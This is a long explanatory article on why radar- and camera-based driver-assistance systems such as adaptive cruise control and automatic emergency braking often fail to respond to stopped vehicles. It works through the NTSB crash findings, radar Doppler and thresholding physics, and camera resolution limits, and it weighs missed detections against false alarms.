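# Why driver-assistance systems miss stopped vehicles: radar, cameras and the cost of false alarms

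## What driver-assistance systems do, and the two ways they can be wrong

Driver-assistance systems are functions in a car that warn the driver, brake, accelerate or steer while a person remains responsible for the driving. The ones concerned with the road ahead rely on radar, cameras or both. They cope well with moving traffic, but cars using them have driven into fire trucks, barriers and disabled cars that stood still in the lane. One such crash happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a Tesla had spent 29 minutes of a 66-minute trip under its Autopilot system, mostly following other vehicles, when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and the Tesla accelerated into a parked fire truck. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents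 in the United States.)

A fire truck with its emergency lights on is hard for a person to overlook, and the Tesla had both a radar and a forward-facing camera. Such crashes happen partly because of limits on what those sensors can measure, and partly because engineers choose not to make the car brake for every motionless reflection, since it would then also brake for signs and bridges. How much each reason matters depends on which of the Tesla's three relevant functions one expects to act.

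### Three functions that respond to the vehicle ahead

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a comfort system. It holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for ACC, gives the goal as relieving the driver "in a convenient manner". Tesla's owner's manual warned that its version was "not a collision warning or avoidance system".

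Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely frontal crash but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), AEB is meant to avoid or mitigate a collision, so a system that only slows the vehicle before impact still partly serves its purpose.

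ACC and AEB also differ in how hard they may brake. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the ISO limit for ACC as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) adds a limit of 2.5 m/s³ on how quickly braking may build up. AEB can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), according to *Autonomous Emergency Braking (for Vulnerable Road Users)*, a page from Latin NCAP, the Latin American car-safety rating program.

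Those ceilings determine how early each function has to start braking. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. From 70 mph (31.3 m/s), that is 140 m at 3.5 m/s² (ACC) and 50 m at 1 g (AEB). Engineers usually express such margins as time to collision (TTC), the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. ACC would have to start braking at a TTC of about 4.5 seconds, while AEB could wait until 1.6 seconds. ACC also builds up its braking gradually, which adds another 20 m or so. It therefore has to react to a stationary target at roughly three times the distance AEB does, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) notes that the risk of false detections and wrong targets grows with distance.

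In *Will it stop?* (2026), Cellina, Donà and colleagues drove two recent production cars at a stationary dummy car on a Dutch proving ground. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) on, mild braking began at widely varying times to collision, above 3.6 seconds in a few runs. When a person drove and only automatic emergency braking (AEB) could intervene, mild and hard braking began late and almost together. The warning sounded a median of about one second before the braking.

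Their results also suggest that ACC can respond to a stopped vehicle. In 26 standard runs at 40 to 120 km/h, ACC stopped the car nearly every time, though somewhat less reliably from 80 km/h upward. AEB stopped it every time below 40 km/h and less consistently above. The tests used two cars on a straight track, and the drivers knew the target was there, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the systems would perform on a crowded highway. An emergency function may also have completed some of the ACC stops, because braking in those runs sometimes exceeded 5 m/s², which is more than the ISO limit for ACC, at a TTC of around one second.

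Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, combines ACC with lane centering, so the car controls both its speed and its steering. Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. Partial automation does not necessarily include AEB. The NTSB found that a driver of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E could switch AEB off and keep using the hands-free mode.

### From echo to brake command

A driver-assistance system processes sensor data in several steps before it brakes, and it can lose track of a stopped vehicle at any of them. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2020) describes the typical steps for a warning system with a camera and a radar. Software first turns the raw signals into distances and velocities. A Kalman filter then tracks the "most important object" ahead, correcting its estimate of the object's position and speed with each new measurement.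 The warning logic uses the filter's predictions to determine whether a collision is coming.

The software first has to detect an object by picking it out of the radar echoes or the camera image. Radar does this well for moving objects because of the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency with closing speed. A stopped car has much the same shift as the clutter around it, which is the echoes from the road surface, guardrails and signs. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) accordingly describes radar as more likely to lose slow or still objects.

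The next step is tracking, which links detections over time to give the system a history of each object. Even a short gap in detection can delay braking. In simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as newly detected when it reappeared. Braking started an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal, and 27.3 percent of the highway runs ended in a collision. The gaps were artificial, so that percentage is not an estimate of what happens on real roads, but a few lost measurements are enough to trigger the same mechanism.

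In the classification step, the system decides what the object is. Tesla told the NTSB that its system could be slow to classify a vehicle as a target, or fail to do so, if the vehicle had a complex or unusual shape. A fire truck parked diagonally across a lane seems to fit that description.

Even when a system classifies a vehicle correctly, it must also predict whether the car will hit it, and that prediction can be wrong. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, built a last-resort braking channel for a research vehicle, using lidar (ranging by laser) instead of radar. It keeps only the returns inside the corridor that the car's body will sweep. In simulation, they placed a static obstacle at the outer edge of that corridor and varied the car's speed and turning radius. A corridor that followed the car's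 true swept path caught the obstacle in every trial, early enough to stop. A parallelogram caught it too late, and a simple strip often missed it. Too wide a region can cause false alarms, because curbs and parked cars beside a bend appear to be in the way. Their system also had access to the planned route, whereas production AEB, as they describe it, works from a list of tracked objects without a planned trajectory.

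In threat assessment, the system then determines whether braking has become urgent. Time to collision (TTC) is one common measure. Pan and colleagues separately score whether an object occupies the corridor and whether the time left to brake is running out. The condition usually has to persist over several scans before the system brakes, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. This confirmation delays braking, and at 70 mph the car travels about 3 m for every tenth of a second of delay.

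A system can correctly decide to brake and still not brake hard enough. The 2021 paper on ACC limits compares two approaches to a stopped car. With a generous deceleration limit, the car braked to a standstill. With a tighter one, the driver had to take over at 10 m/s (22 mph), when the gap was already unsafe. AEB can also withhold braking when the driver steers, since steering can count as a sign that the driver is already dealing with the hazard. Cellina and colleagues therefore told their test drivers to steer as little as possible.

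When a crash report records no braking, that alone does not identify which step failed. The radar may have received no usable echo, or the program may have discarded a good one.

### False positives and missed detections

A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning or braking when there is no hazard. Drivers call the braking kind phantom braking. A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when there is a hazard and the system responds too late to help or not at all. The Culver City warning, which came half a second before impact, therefore counts as a miss. So does a case in which the sensors registered the vehicle but the software did not act. The word "detection" is a little misleading because the error can occur anywhere in the system, not only in the sensors.

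It is easy to avoid one error while ignoring the other. A car that never brakes by itself produces no phantom braking. The prototype in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) came close to the other extreme, braking in every staged threat scenario and also in all three sessions deliberately staged without a threat. Three sessions are far too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, but the perfect score on threats means little without the false-alarm result. The paper links the false alarms to the system's low confidence threshold, the minimum confidence it needed before acting.

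False alarms can also cause harm, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A false warning sound does less harm, and the Ford system that the NTSB examined required less certainty for a warning than for emergency braking. The eCFR text limits both errors for most new light vehicles built from September 2029. It requires AEB to avoid a stopped lead vehicle in specified tests, and it forbids the system from adding 0.25 g or more of braking in a test with a steel plate on the road.

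### Three cases of "stationary"

Everyday language calls anything at rest stationary, but a driver-assistance system may handle three such cases quite differently.

In the first case, the car's sensors track a moving vehicle until it stops, like the last car in a traffic jam. The system already has a track, which began when the object was moving like a vehicle. Under the ISO standard, full-speed-range ACC should stop in this situation, within the limits of its braking. At a minimum, the car must be able to stop behind a vehicle that brakes gradually from below 10 m/s.

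A never-seen-moving vehicle is one that had already stopped when the sensors first picked it up. It may be identical to the car in the traffic jam, but the system has no record of it moving to help identify it as a vehicle. The NTSB reports that Ford defines a stationary vehicle for ACC this way, as one "never interpreted as moving" by the sensors. The same broken-down car can therefore be a never-seen-moving vehicle to a car that arrives a minute later, even if the car behind it tracked it as it stopped. In a cut-out scenario, the vehicle ahead changes lane and suddenly reveals a stopped one, so the system has very little time to respond as well as no record of the stopped vehicle moving.

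The remaining case is fixed structures, such as signs, overpasses and bridge abutments. Braking for an overpass is a false positive, but a system that ignored all structures would fail to brake for a concrete barrier in the car's path. Radar has difficulty telling a sign from a vehicle it has never detected moving, because the two have the same speed, the measurement radar makes best.

An ACC system can drive toward a stopped car without slowing and still conform to the ISO standard, which contains no general requirement to respond to stationary or slow-moving targets. If a system is designed to ignore stationary targets, the manufacturer must disclose this in the owner's manual. "Slow-moving" means below 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is greater, so for a car at 70 mph the exemption covers a vehicle moving at nearly 7 mph. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent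 transport systems* keeps the exemption.

### What remains the driver's task

Standardland's vocabulary entry *level 2 driving automation; partial driving automation* describes a support system that provides sustained steering and speed control, with the expectation that the driver "completes the object and event detection and response". The driver therefore has to watch the road the whole time, notice a stopped vehicle, and brake or steer around it if the car does not. This duty remains even when a system allows the driver to take their hands off the wheel.

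AEB does not change the driver's role either. For this reason, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), from the engineering society that defined the levels, excludes such momentary interventions from driving automation. The driver formally keeps the task, but that does not explain why the car failed to respond. A driver who has watched the system handle an hour of traffic may have little reason to suspect that a parked truck is a different problem.

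### Where the evidence comes from

Any one crash has several possible explanations, and each kind of evidence can only partly narrow them down. Sensor physics can show what a radar or camera could have measured, regardless of how the software used it. Decision theory can explain when it makes sense to ignore a weak signal, given the consequences of the two errors. Manufacturers' manuals and statements to investigators may reveal what the systems were deliberately designed to exclude. The 2018 and 2019 crashes can help establish which functions acted and when, and recorded sensor data from two 2024 crashes may also help locate the step at which the system lost the stopped vehicle. Complaints, defect investigations and crash statistics can help estimate how often each error occurs in ordinary driving. Track tests can show what current cars do under known conditions and how much more the US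 braking rule will require of them.

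## What radar can and cannot tell about a stopped vehicle

Most forward-facing car radars transmit at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. A stopped car reflects these waves as well as a moving one does, and the radar normally receives the echo. A common explanation for crashes into parked vehicles, that radar cannot see stationary objects, is therefore incorrect. The difficulty is telling the car's echo apart from those of nearby signs, bridges and guardrails.

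### From chirp to detection

The radar transmits a rapid series of chirps, short signals that rise steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang et al., 2026) gives this difference as *f* = 2*SR*/*c*, where *S* is how fast the chirp rises, *R* is the distance and *c* is the speed of light. If the chirp rises by 10 MHz every microsecond, a car 150 m away produces a difference of 10 MHz, because the signal takes one microsecond to get there and back. The radar's range resolution is *c*/(2*B*), where *B* is the bandwidth of the whole chirp, so a 300 MHz chirp can separate two objects half a meter apart in range.

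The radar measures closing speed by comparing the echoes of successive chirps. If the car approaches an object at 70 mph (31.3 m/s), the distance shrinks by about 0.9 mm in 30 microseconds. That is far too little to register as a change in range, but it shortens the round trip by almost half a wavelength, so the phase of the echo changes by almost half a cycle. The rate of this phase change is the Doppler shift, 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the closing speed and *λ* is the wavelength.

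The radar finds the direction of an echo by comparing its phase across a row of antennas. An echo from straight ahead reaches all the antennas at once, while one from the side reaches one end of the row first. For antennas a distance *d* apart, the phase difference is 2π*d* sin *θ*/*λ*, where *θ* is the angle off straight ahead.

Range, angle and Doppler form a three-dimensional grid, which has 12.5 million cells in the RaMOD example. Radars generally pick out the real echoes with an adaptive threshold called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. For each cell, the processor averages the power in the neighboring cells and keeps the echo only if it is stronger than that average multiplied by a set factor. For ordinary receiver noise, the factor is *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1), where *N* is the number of neighbors and *P* is the acceptable probability of a false alarm per cell. With 16 neighbors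 and a *P* of one in a million, an echo has to be about 22 times as strong as the neighboring average. Noise alone would still produce about a dozen false points in the RaMOD grid.

The threshold discards much of the radar data. In the RaMOD example, it left 262 points, of which 157 were static. According to *RODNet* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), conventional processing yields fewer than five points on a nearby car. That may be enough to track something that is clearly moving like a car, but it is little evidence when the shape has to show that the object is a car.

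### The same Doppler shift as the roadside

At 77 GHz, every 1 m/s of closing speed shifts the echo's frequency by about 514 Hz. The values below are for objects 150 m ahead of a car driving at 70 mph.

| Object | Closing speed | Doppler shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car in the lane | 31.3 m/s | 16.1 kHz | Straight ahead |
| Sign or bridge 4.5 m above the sensor | 31.3 m/s | 16.1 kHz | 1.7° up |
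| Guardrail post 3.5 m to the side | 31.3 m/s | 16.1 kHz | 1.3° sideways |
| Car driving at 60 mph | 4.5 m/s | 2.3 kHz | Straight ahead |

The car doing 60 mph stands out because little else on the road has that Doppler shift, but the stopped car has almost the same shift as the sign. The radar approaches a static object at *v* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the object's angle from the direction of travel, so the sign's shift is slightly lower. At 1.7 degrees, the difference is only 7 Hz out of 16,000. To separate two frequencies that close together, a radar would have to observe them for about 0.14 seconds, several times longer than a typical scan.

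In the highway recordings behind *CLOCs-R* (2026), echoes from static structures had measured velocities of about −30 m/s, close to the car's own speed with the sign reversed. In the training data for *Semantic Segmentation of Radar Detections using Convolutions on Point Clouds* (2023), 92 percent of detections belonged to the static class.

Software can use the car's own speed to identify which echoes come from stationary objects, then drop them all. RaMOD does this deliberately because it is designed to find moving road users. It predicts the band of Doppler values that static objects, including parked vehicles, will occupy and blanks it out. Fang and colleagues note that this also removes some road users ahead who are moving much more slowly than the car. This happens because the speed at which the car closes on a static object is the car's speed times the cosine of the object's angle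 from straight ahead. At 70 mph, the car closes at 27 m/s on both a guardrail 30 degrees off to the side and a vehicle straight ahead moving at 9 mph.

RaMOD is a research system, but the practice is common. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, reviewed the literature, test campaigns and owner's manuals. They conclude that radar is well able to detect stationary objects, but that systems often neglect those detections to avoid braking for overhead structures, especially when the object was not moving earlier. When such a system misses a vehicle it never detected moving, the cause is therefore a design choice rather than a missing echo. Cvijetic gives a similar account in *Perceiving with Confidence*, an NVIDIA engineering post: classical processing cannot tell whether a dense, stationary cluster of reflections is a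 railing, a broken-down car or an overpass. Neither source shows what a particular production car does, and some manufacturers filter out stationary detections only above a certain speed.

*NVRadarNet* (Popov, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2022) goes further and says that traditional methods can often fail to detect stationary objects at all. This seems to contradict Scholtes and Eckstein, but they could both be right because the detection threshold adapts to the neighboring cells. Suppose that a car's echo is 100 times as strong as the noise. If the car is moving, the neighboring cells contain only noise, and the echo easily exceeds the threshold of 22 times the noise. If it is stopped beside a guardrail, two of its 16 neighboring cells might contain posts that also reflect at 100 times the noise. The neighborhood average then rises to about 13 times the noise and the threshold to nearly 300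 times, so the radar doesn't detect the car. Engineers know about this effect and can rank the neighboring cells instead of averaging them, as one of the comparison methods in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) does. Still, the claim that the echo always arrives needs a qualification, because the threshold can remove a strong echo before any software considers what it came from.

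The static group can also include moving vehicles. Doppler measures only motion toward or away from the radar, even in the newer sensors in *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026), so a truck crossing the road at right angles has almost the same Doppler shift as the road signs behind it. *Dynamic Occupancy Grids for Object Detection* (2024) describes a related failure in a radar system that maps occupied space. When the system missed road users, it had generally mapped them but classified them as static.

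Radar can also misread the speed of a stopped vehicle when the car approaches it fast. The phase of an echo can change by at most half a cycle between chirps before the reading becomes ambiguous, which limits the measurable speed to *λ*/4*T*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *T* is the time between chirps. For the radar in RaMOD, the limit was about 23 m/s. When the car drove at 28 m/s, static objects ahead appeared to be moving away at 18 m/s. Software can predict and correct this error. But a radar that uses its transmit antennas in turn to improve angular resolution has a longer *T*, which lowers the maximum speed it can measure unambiguously.

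It is hard to find measurements of how much worse radar detects slow or stopped traffic in practice. Zhu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring*, compared a commercial radar with drone video at a highway merge in Texas. The radar detected 65 percent of vehicles in free-flowing traffic and 54 percent in congestion. They attribute part of the drop to processing that is less sensitive to slow vehicles. However, vehicles in congestion also hide one another, and this was a 24 GHz unit on a roadside pole, where the background does not move relative to the sensor. The result supports the general mechanism but is weak evidence for the size of the effect in a car.

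### Lanes and overhead signs at 150 m

Since Doppler does not help with a stopped car, the radar has to use direction to determine whether the car is in the lane. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) needs about 140 m to stop from 70 mph, so the radar has to do this from around 150 m away, where a 3.5 m wide lane covers only 1.3 degrees.

As a rule of thumb, a row of *N* antennas spaced half a wavelength apart can separate two objects that are 2/*N* radians apart. The single-chip radar in RaMOD has two transmit and four receive antennas, which act like a row of eight. Its resolution is therefore about 14 degrees, or 37 m at a distance of 150 m, which is wider than most highways. In *RadarOSV*, Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added a much larger radar that resolves about 1.3 degrees, which is 0.7 m at 30 m and a full lane at 150 m.

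A radar can locate a single reflector more precisely than these figures suggest if nothing else is in the same range and Doppler cell. A moving car usually has a cell to itself, but a stopped car may share its cell with a signpost or guardrail at the same distance. The radar may then report one point somewhere between them.

Automotive radar usually measures height less well than horizontal angle. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) explains that most automotive radars use their antennas to measure horizontal angle, since cars move in a plane. Without elevation data, the radar cannot determine whether the car could safely pass under, through or over an object. A sign 4.5 m above the sensor and 150 m away is only 1.7 degrees above horizontal, so a radar with coarse height resolution would place it on the road.

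Radar can eventually tell an overhead sign from a stopped car because the sign leaves the beam as the radar gets closer. Scholtes and Eckstein note that automotive radars have a rather small vertical opening angle. If the beam reaches 5 degrees above the horizontal, the sign drops out of it at about 51 m, while a stopped car stays in view. AEB has to start braking from 70 mph at about that distance, so waiting for the echo to disappear might leave it barely enough room. ACC would have had to start braking nearly 90 m earlier.

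The car's pitch adds to the uncertainty. If the nose dips by one degree, the radar's line of sight drops by 2.6 m at 150 m, more than half the height difference between the sign and the sensor. Scholtes and Eckstein list hills and hard braking among the reasons a target can leave the field of view, and dips in the road as a possible source of false alarms.

### Structures that resemble a stopped car

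Bridges and sign gantries are the hardest case because, seen from above, they are in the car's path. These structures accounted for two of ten false AEB activations in a driving campaign that Scholtes and Eckstein cite.

A radar without vertical antennas can estimate an object's height from reflections off the road. According to *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023), the signal can travel directly or bounce off the road, both on the way out and on the way back. These four echoes alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the distance changes, and the combined signal fades in and out faster for higher objects. For a sensor half a meter above a flat road, a sign 5 m up goes through about four fades between 150 m and 100 m, while the rear of a car 0.7 m up goes through less than one. Earlier work by Diewald and colleagues used this effect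 to distinguish bridges from stationary vehicles. But the car has to cover those 50 m first, which takes 1.6 seconds at 70 mph.

Guardrails produce many strong detections, particularly from their posts. Scholtes and Eckstein report that software can mistake such roadside echoes for stationary road users, or even for an object traveling at the car's own speed. But guardrails also mark the edge of the road, so software that recognizes them can ignore whatever lies beyond.

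A small metal object can return a strong radar echo and a large vehicle a weak one, because the strength of an echo depends heavily on shape and material. Drink cans and metal plates on the road have both triggered false braking. Cars return the strongest echo when their front, rear or side squarely faces the radar, so one parked at an angle is harder to detect. The radar may miss a flat trailer altogether, or it may detect the cab in front of the trailer and report too great a distance.

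Radar sometimes detects an object where there is none. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) describes three common ways in which these ghosts arise. A signal can bounce around beneath a truck and appear to come from behind it. It can reflect off a guardrail, so that a vehicle appears in the wrong direction. Or it can travel back and forth twice between the radar car and an object, which doubles both the measured distance and the measured closing speed. A stopped car 60 m ahead of a car doing 70 mph can therefore also produce a ghost at 120 m with a closing speed of 140 mph, the same as an oncoming car doing 70 mph.

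Kopp and colleagues developed rules to remove only the moving ghosts. They left out stationary detections because, when there is no object at the detected position, there is no way to tell whether the echo is a ghost or a reflection from the ground. The rules therefore don't help with a stopped car. Ghosts remain an open research problem. In *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, Kweon and Monga (2026) improved the estimates used to identify them, particularly for weak signals, but showed this in numerical experiments, not on the road.

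Curves make it harder to tell whether a stopped object is in the lane. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the lane has shifted sideways by 11 m at a distance of 150 m. A stopped car in the lane then appears more than 4 degrees off to the side, while the object straight ahead may be a sign on the verge. The software has to predict the bend to tell which object is in the lane, and a 20 percent error in its estimate of the curvature moves the predicted lane by more than 2 m. It can also track where moving vehicles ahead go, but not when the only vehicle ahead is parked.

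### Imaging radar and height

Imaging radar, often called 4D radar, measures elevation as well as range, horizontal angle and Doppler. It uses many more antennas, including some stacked vertically. By the same rule of thumb as before, separating a car from a sign above it at 150 m would take a column of about 67 antennas, about 13 cm tall. At 50 m, about 22 antennas would be enough. Designers can leave gaps in the array to save hardware, but this tends to strengthen sidelobes, the false directions in which an array also picks up signals.

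The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists remaining problems with this hardware. The echoes are still sparse and unevenly distributed, height accuracy depends on the array's size, calibration and sidelobes, and reflections over indirect paths still cause false and missing detections. The 2024 RaDelft paper presents a frame from a drive under a wide, fairly low bridge as challenging even for a high-resolution radar. The 2025 elevation-mapping paper uses a cheaper, off-the-shelf radar with few vertical antennas and combines measurements from successive positions of the moving car.

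*Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (Tatarchenko and Rambach, 2023) gives the most relevant figures on telling cars from structures. The Bosch researchers collected about 189,000 samples, each containing the reflections from one object in one measurement cycle. They trained a small neural network on 70 percent of the samples and used the rest to validate and test it. The categories included cars, "overridable" objects such as cans and manhole covers, and "underridable" ones such as bridges and street lights. When also given data from the radar spectrum, the network correctly classified 98 percent of cars, 90 percent of overridable objects and 96 percent of underridable ones.

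These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the system classifies stopped cars. The network received each object's speed over the ground as an input, and the test data included moving cars, which are easy to distinguish from manhole covers by speed. Tatarchenko and Rambach do not report results for stopped cars alone. Height can also be an unreliable cue. In one error they analyzed, the network classified a manhole cover as something the car could drive under, and removing the single highest elevation reading corrected it.

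### Building up echoes over time

A stationary object has one advantage for radar, which is that its successive echoes can be added together. Once the software has corrected for the car's own movement, those echoes should fall in the same place, whereas echoes from a moving object smear. *RadarScenes* (2021) gives this as the reason researchers often treat static and moving objects as separate tasks, with longer accumulation for the static ones. *DoppDrive* (Haitman and Bialer, 2025) describes the smearing as a problem to overcome when using accumulation to fill in sparse long-range data.

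Combining several seconds of radar scans can show much more than a single scan. For *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning*, Narula, Iannucci and Humphreys (2020) drove through Austin, Texas, with low-cost car radars. A single scan produced only sparse points, from which it was nearly impossible to make out the surroundings. Five seconds of scans showed rows of parked cars and building fronts clearly enough for the car to determine its position to within 50 cm in 95 percent of cases.

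Five seconds is too long to wait before braking, because a car at 70 mph travels 156 m in that time, more than the distance ACC needs to stop. Narula and colleagues also found that returns from beyond 50 m were mostly clutter, so accumulating more of them does not reveal a car. Popov and colleagues use a more practical half second, during which the car covers 16 m. If the radar has no height information, accumulation also doesn't help distinguish a car from a bridge, because both stay in the same place.

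### Neural networks on radar data

Neural networks can learn patterns in radar echoes that are hard to write as rules. NVRadarNet, a network from Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses the points that remain after thresholding the signals from eight radars around the car. Human annotators labeled the vehicles in lidar data because they could not reliably recognize them in the radar points. Popov and colleagues report that the network can accurately distinguish stationary cars from stationary background.

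The network's published scores fall steeply with distance. The F-score combines the share of real vehicles that the network finds with the share of its detections that are real, with 1 being a perfect score. For vehicles it was 0.73 within 10 m, 0.33 at 40 to 70 m, and 0.22 at 70 to 100 m. Errors in the lidar labels count against the network, so its true performance may be somewhat better. But the researchers excluded vehicles within 70 m that returned fewer than four radar points, which are the hardest to find. The test stopped at 100 m and did not separate parked cars from moving ones, so it does not show that the network can recognize a stopped car at the distance ACC requires.

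Other networks use the radar data before thresholding, when it still contains weak echoes. One of them, RODNet, by Wang and colleagues, reached 86 percent average precision and 88 percent average recall across cars, cyclists and pedestrians. This approach needs a radar that outputs the data before thresholding. Popov and colleagues note that commercial automotive radars often provide only the thresholded points, which is why NVRadarNet starts from those.

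Newer networks for imaging radar score higher than their predecessors, but again mostly in tests on mixed traffic. In *DRIFT*, Pei, Palffy and Gavrila (2026) report a score of 52.6 percent on a public dataset from Delft, compared with 45.4 percent for an established method. The score is mean average precision, which penalizes both misses and false detections. It combines moving and stationary objects, and there is reason to suspect that it would be lower for stationary objects alone. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study on the same dataset in which removing the Doppler data cut a detector's score from 38.0 to 29.1. Much of the detector's success evidently depended on speed, which does not distinguish a parked car from its surroundings.

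The way researchers label their data contributes to the gap. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) sorts radar points into static and moving, but its dataset does not individually label detections from static objects, and its missed-detection rates by distance apply only to moving objects. RaMOD's main result, 80.8 percent mean average precision, also excludes parked cars by design. A system can therefore improve on these benchmarks without getting better at detecting stopped vehicles.

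RadarOSV addresses the problem more directly because it predicts which parts of the space ahead are occupied, whether or not it can identify the object. That could in principle let a car stop for a vehicle that the radar has failed to recognize. The system combines one radar that has fine angular resolution with another that measures a wider range of speeds. Adding the second radar raised accuracy across four classes of road user from 63.1 to 75.5 percent. But Fang and colleagues show familiar failures, in which the system labeled cars creeping along in a queue as static and a roadside structure as a large vehicle. RadarOSV's mapping component beat an earlier occupancy system by 40.7 to 34.3 percent in average overlap with the true scene, but the reported comparison covered only the first 12.8 m in front of the car, a distance it would travel in 0.4 seconds at 70 mph.

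## What cameras add, and what happens when the sensors disagree

A camera can recognize a stopped car by its appearance, whether or not the car has ever moved. This complements radar, which has trouble telling a stationary vehicle from a sign or a guardrail. But a single camera doesn't measure distance or speed directly, so software has to infer both from an image in which a distant car is only a few pixels wide.

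### Finding a vehicle in the image

The software that finds vehicles is usually a neural network trained on many labeled pictures. For each frame, it outputs boxes around likely vehicles and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system ignores boxes that score below a threshold. The network does best when the object in the road resembles its training pictures and covers enough pixels to show some detail.

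The number of pixels an object covers depends on the lens and the sensor. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested a production-grade camera with a 52-degree horizontal field of view. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, report that the image from a Tesla Model 3's front camera is 1,280 pixels wide. A camera with that field of view and image width would have a focal length *f* of 640/tan 26°, or about 1,310 pixels. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* covers *fW*/*Z* pixels. The table applies this formula to a stopped car 1.8 m wide, approached at 70 mph.

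| Distance | Width in the image | Growth of the image | Distance error if the width is off by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 16 pixels | 3 pixels per second | 10 m |
| 100 m | 24 pixels | 7 pixels per second | 4 m |
| 50 m | 47 pixels | 30 pixels per second | 1 m |

Halving the lens's angle of view would roughly double the number of pixels on the car, but the camera would then capture less of the neighboring lanes and of the road around a bend.

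Software can calculate the time to collision (TTC) by dividing the width of the car's image by the rate at which it grows, without needing the car's true size or distance. At 150 m, however, the image grows very slowly. Over half a second, a stopped car widens by 1.8 pixels, while a car driving ahead at 60 mph would widen by 0.2 pixels. If the measured growth of the stopped car is off by one pixel, the estimated TTC could be anything from about 3 to 11 seconds. Software can reduce this error by locating edges to a fraction of a pixel, but it still needs several frames to tell that the car ahead has stopped.

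### Judging the distance

Software can also estimate a car's distance from where its tires meet the road in the image. On a flat road, a point at distance *Z* appears *fH*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, where *H* is the camera's height. For a camera 1.3 m up, the tires of a car 150 m away are only 11 pixels below the horizon. If the nose of the car carrying the camera rises or dips by a tenth of a degree, the image shifts by about 2 pixels, and without a correction the software would place the other car at 125 m or 188 m.

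*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the camera supplier Mobileye, describes a way to reduce this error. The software finds the vehicle's horizontal and vertical edges, picks out the bottom edge, and uses its height in the image to calculate the vehicle's real width. Because the real width stays the same as the distance changes, a Kalman filter can average the width estimates over time. The software then divides the averaged width by the width in the latest image to get a steadier distance estimate.

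This works well for a vehicle that the car has followed for a while. A vehicle that the system has never detected moving often first appears far away, where both measurements contain large errors, according to the application. The filter may need a few seconds to settle, and by then a car at highway speed may have covered much of the distance to the vehicle. Newer systems often use a neural network to estimate the distance, but a small image still limits the information available to it.

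Published errors vary widely. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) used road geometry and found typical errors of 6 to 7 m on three public datasets, with lidar as the reference. *RICCARDO* (2025), a method for combining camera and radar, started from a newer camera network whose average error for cars was 0.65 m. Adding radar reduced this to 0.38 m. These smaller errors come from nuScenes, a driving dataset whose standard tests cover only about the nearest 50 m, and they exclude cars the camera missed.

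### Darkness and flashing lights

Perez and colleagues mounted their camera and a production radar on a sedan and drove it at dummy cars on a test track, including stationary ones. They used the 2026 test conditions of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, which include near-darkness. At night, the camera detected the targets much less often and estimated their distance and speed less accurately. Darkness hardly affected the radar, because it emits its own signal. They tested only one camera and one radar, but the difference is what we would expect from the physics.

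The network behind RICCARDO shows a similar drop on real roads, from a mean average precision of 60 percent by day to 40 percent at night. The night sample was only about 600 frames, and the score covers pedestrians and other objects as well as cars.

An unlit car is harder still to detect, because much of what a camera can see of a vehicle at night is its lights. Stein and colleagues' patent application lists the cues its system uses after dark: the patch of road lit by the other car's headlights, which appears as a bright line beneath the car, and spots of light from lamps or reflectors. A car with a dead battery has only its reflectors, and they may face away from the camera if the car has spun.

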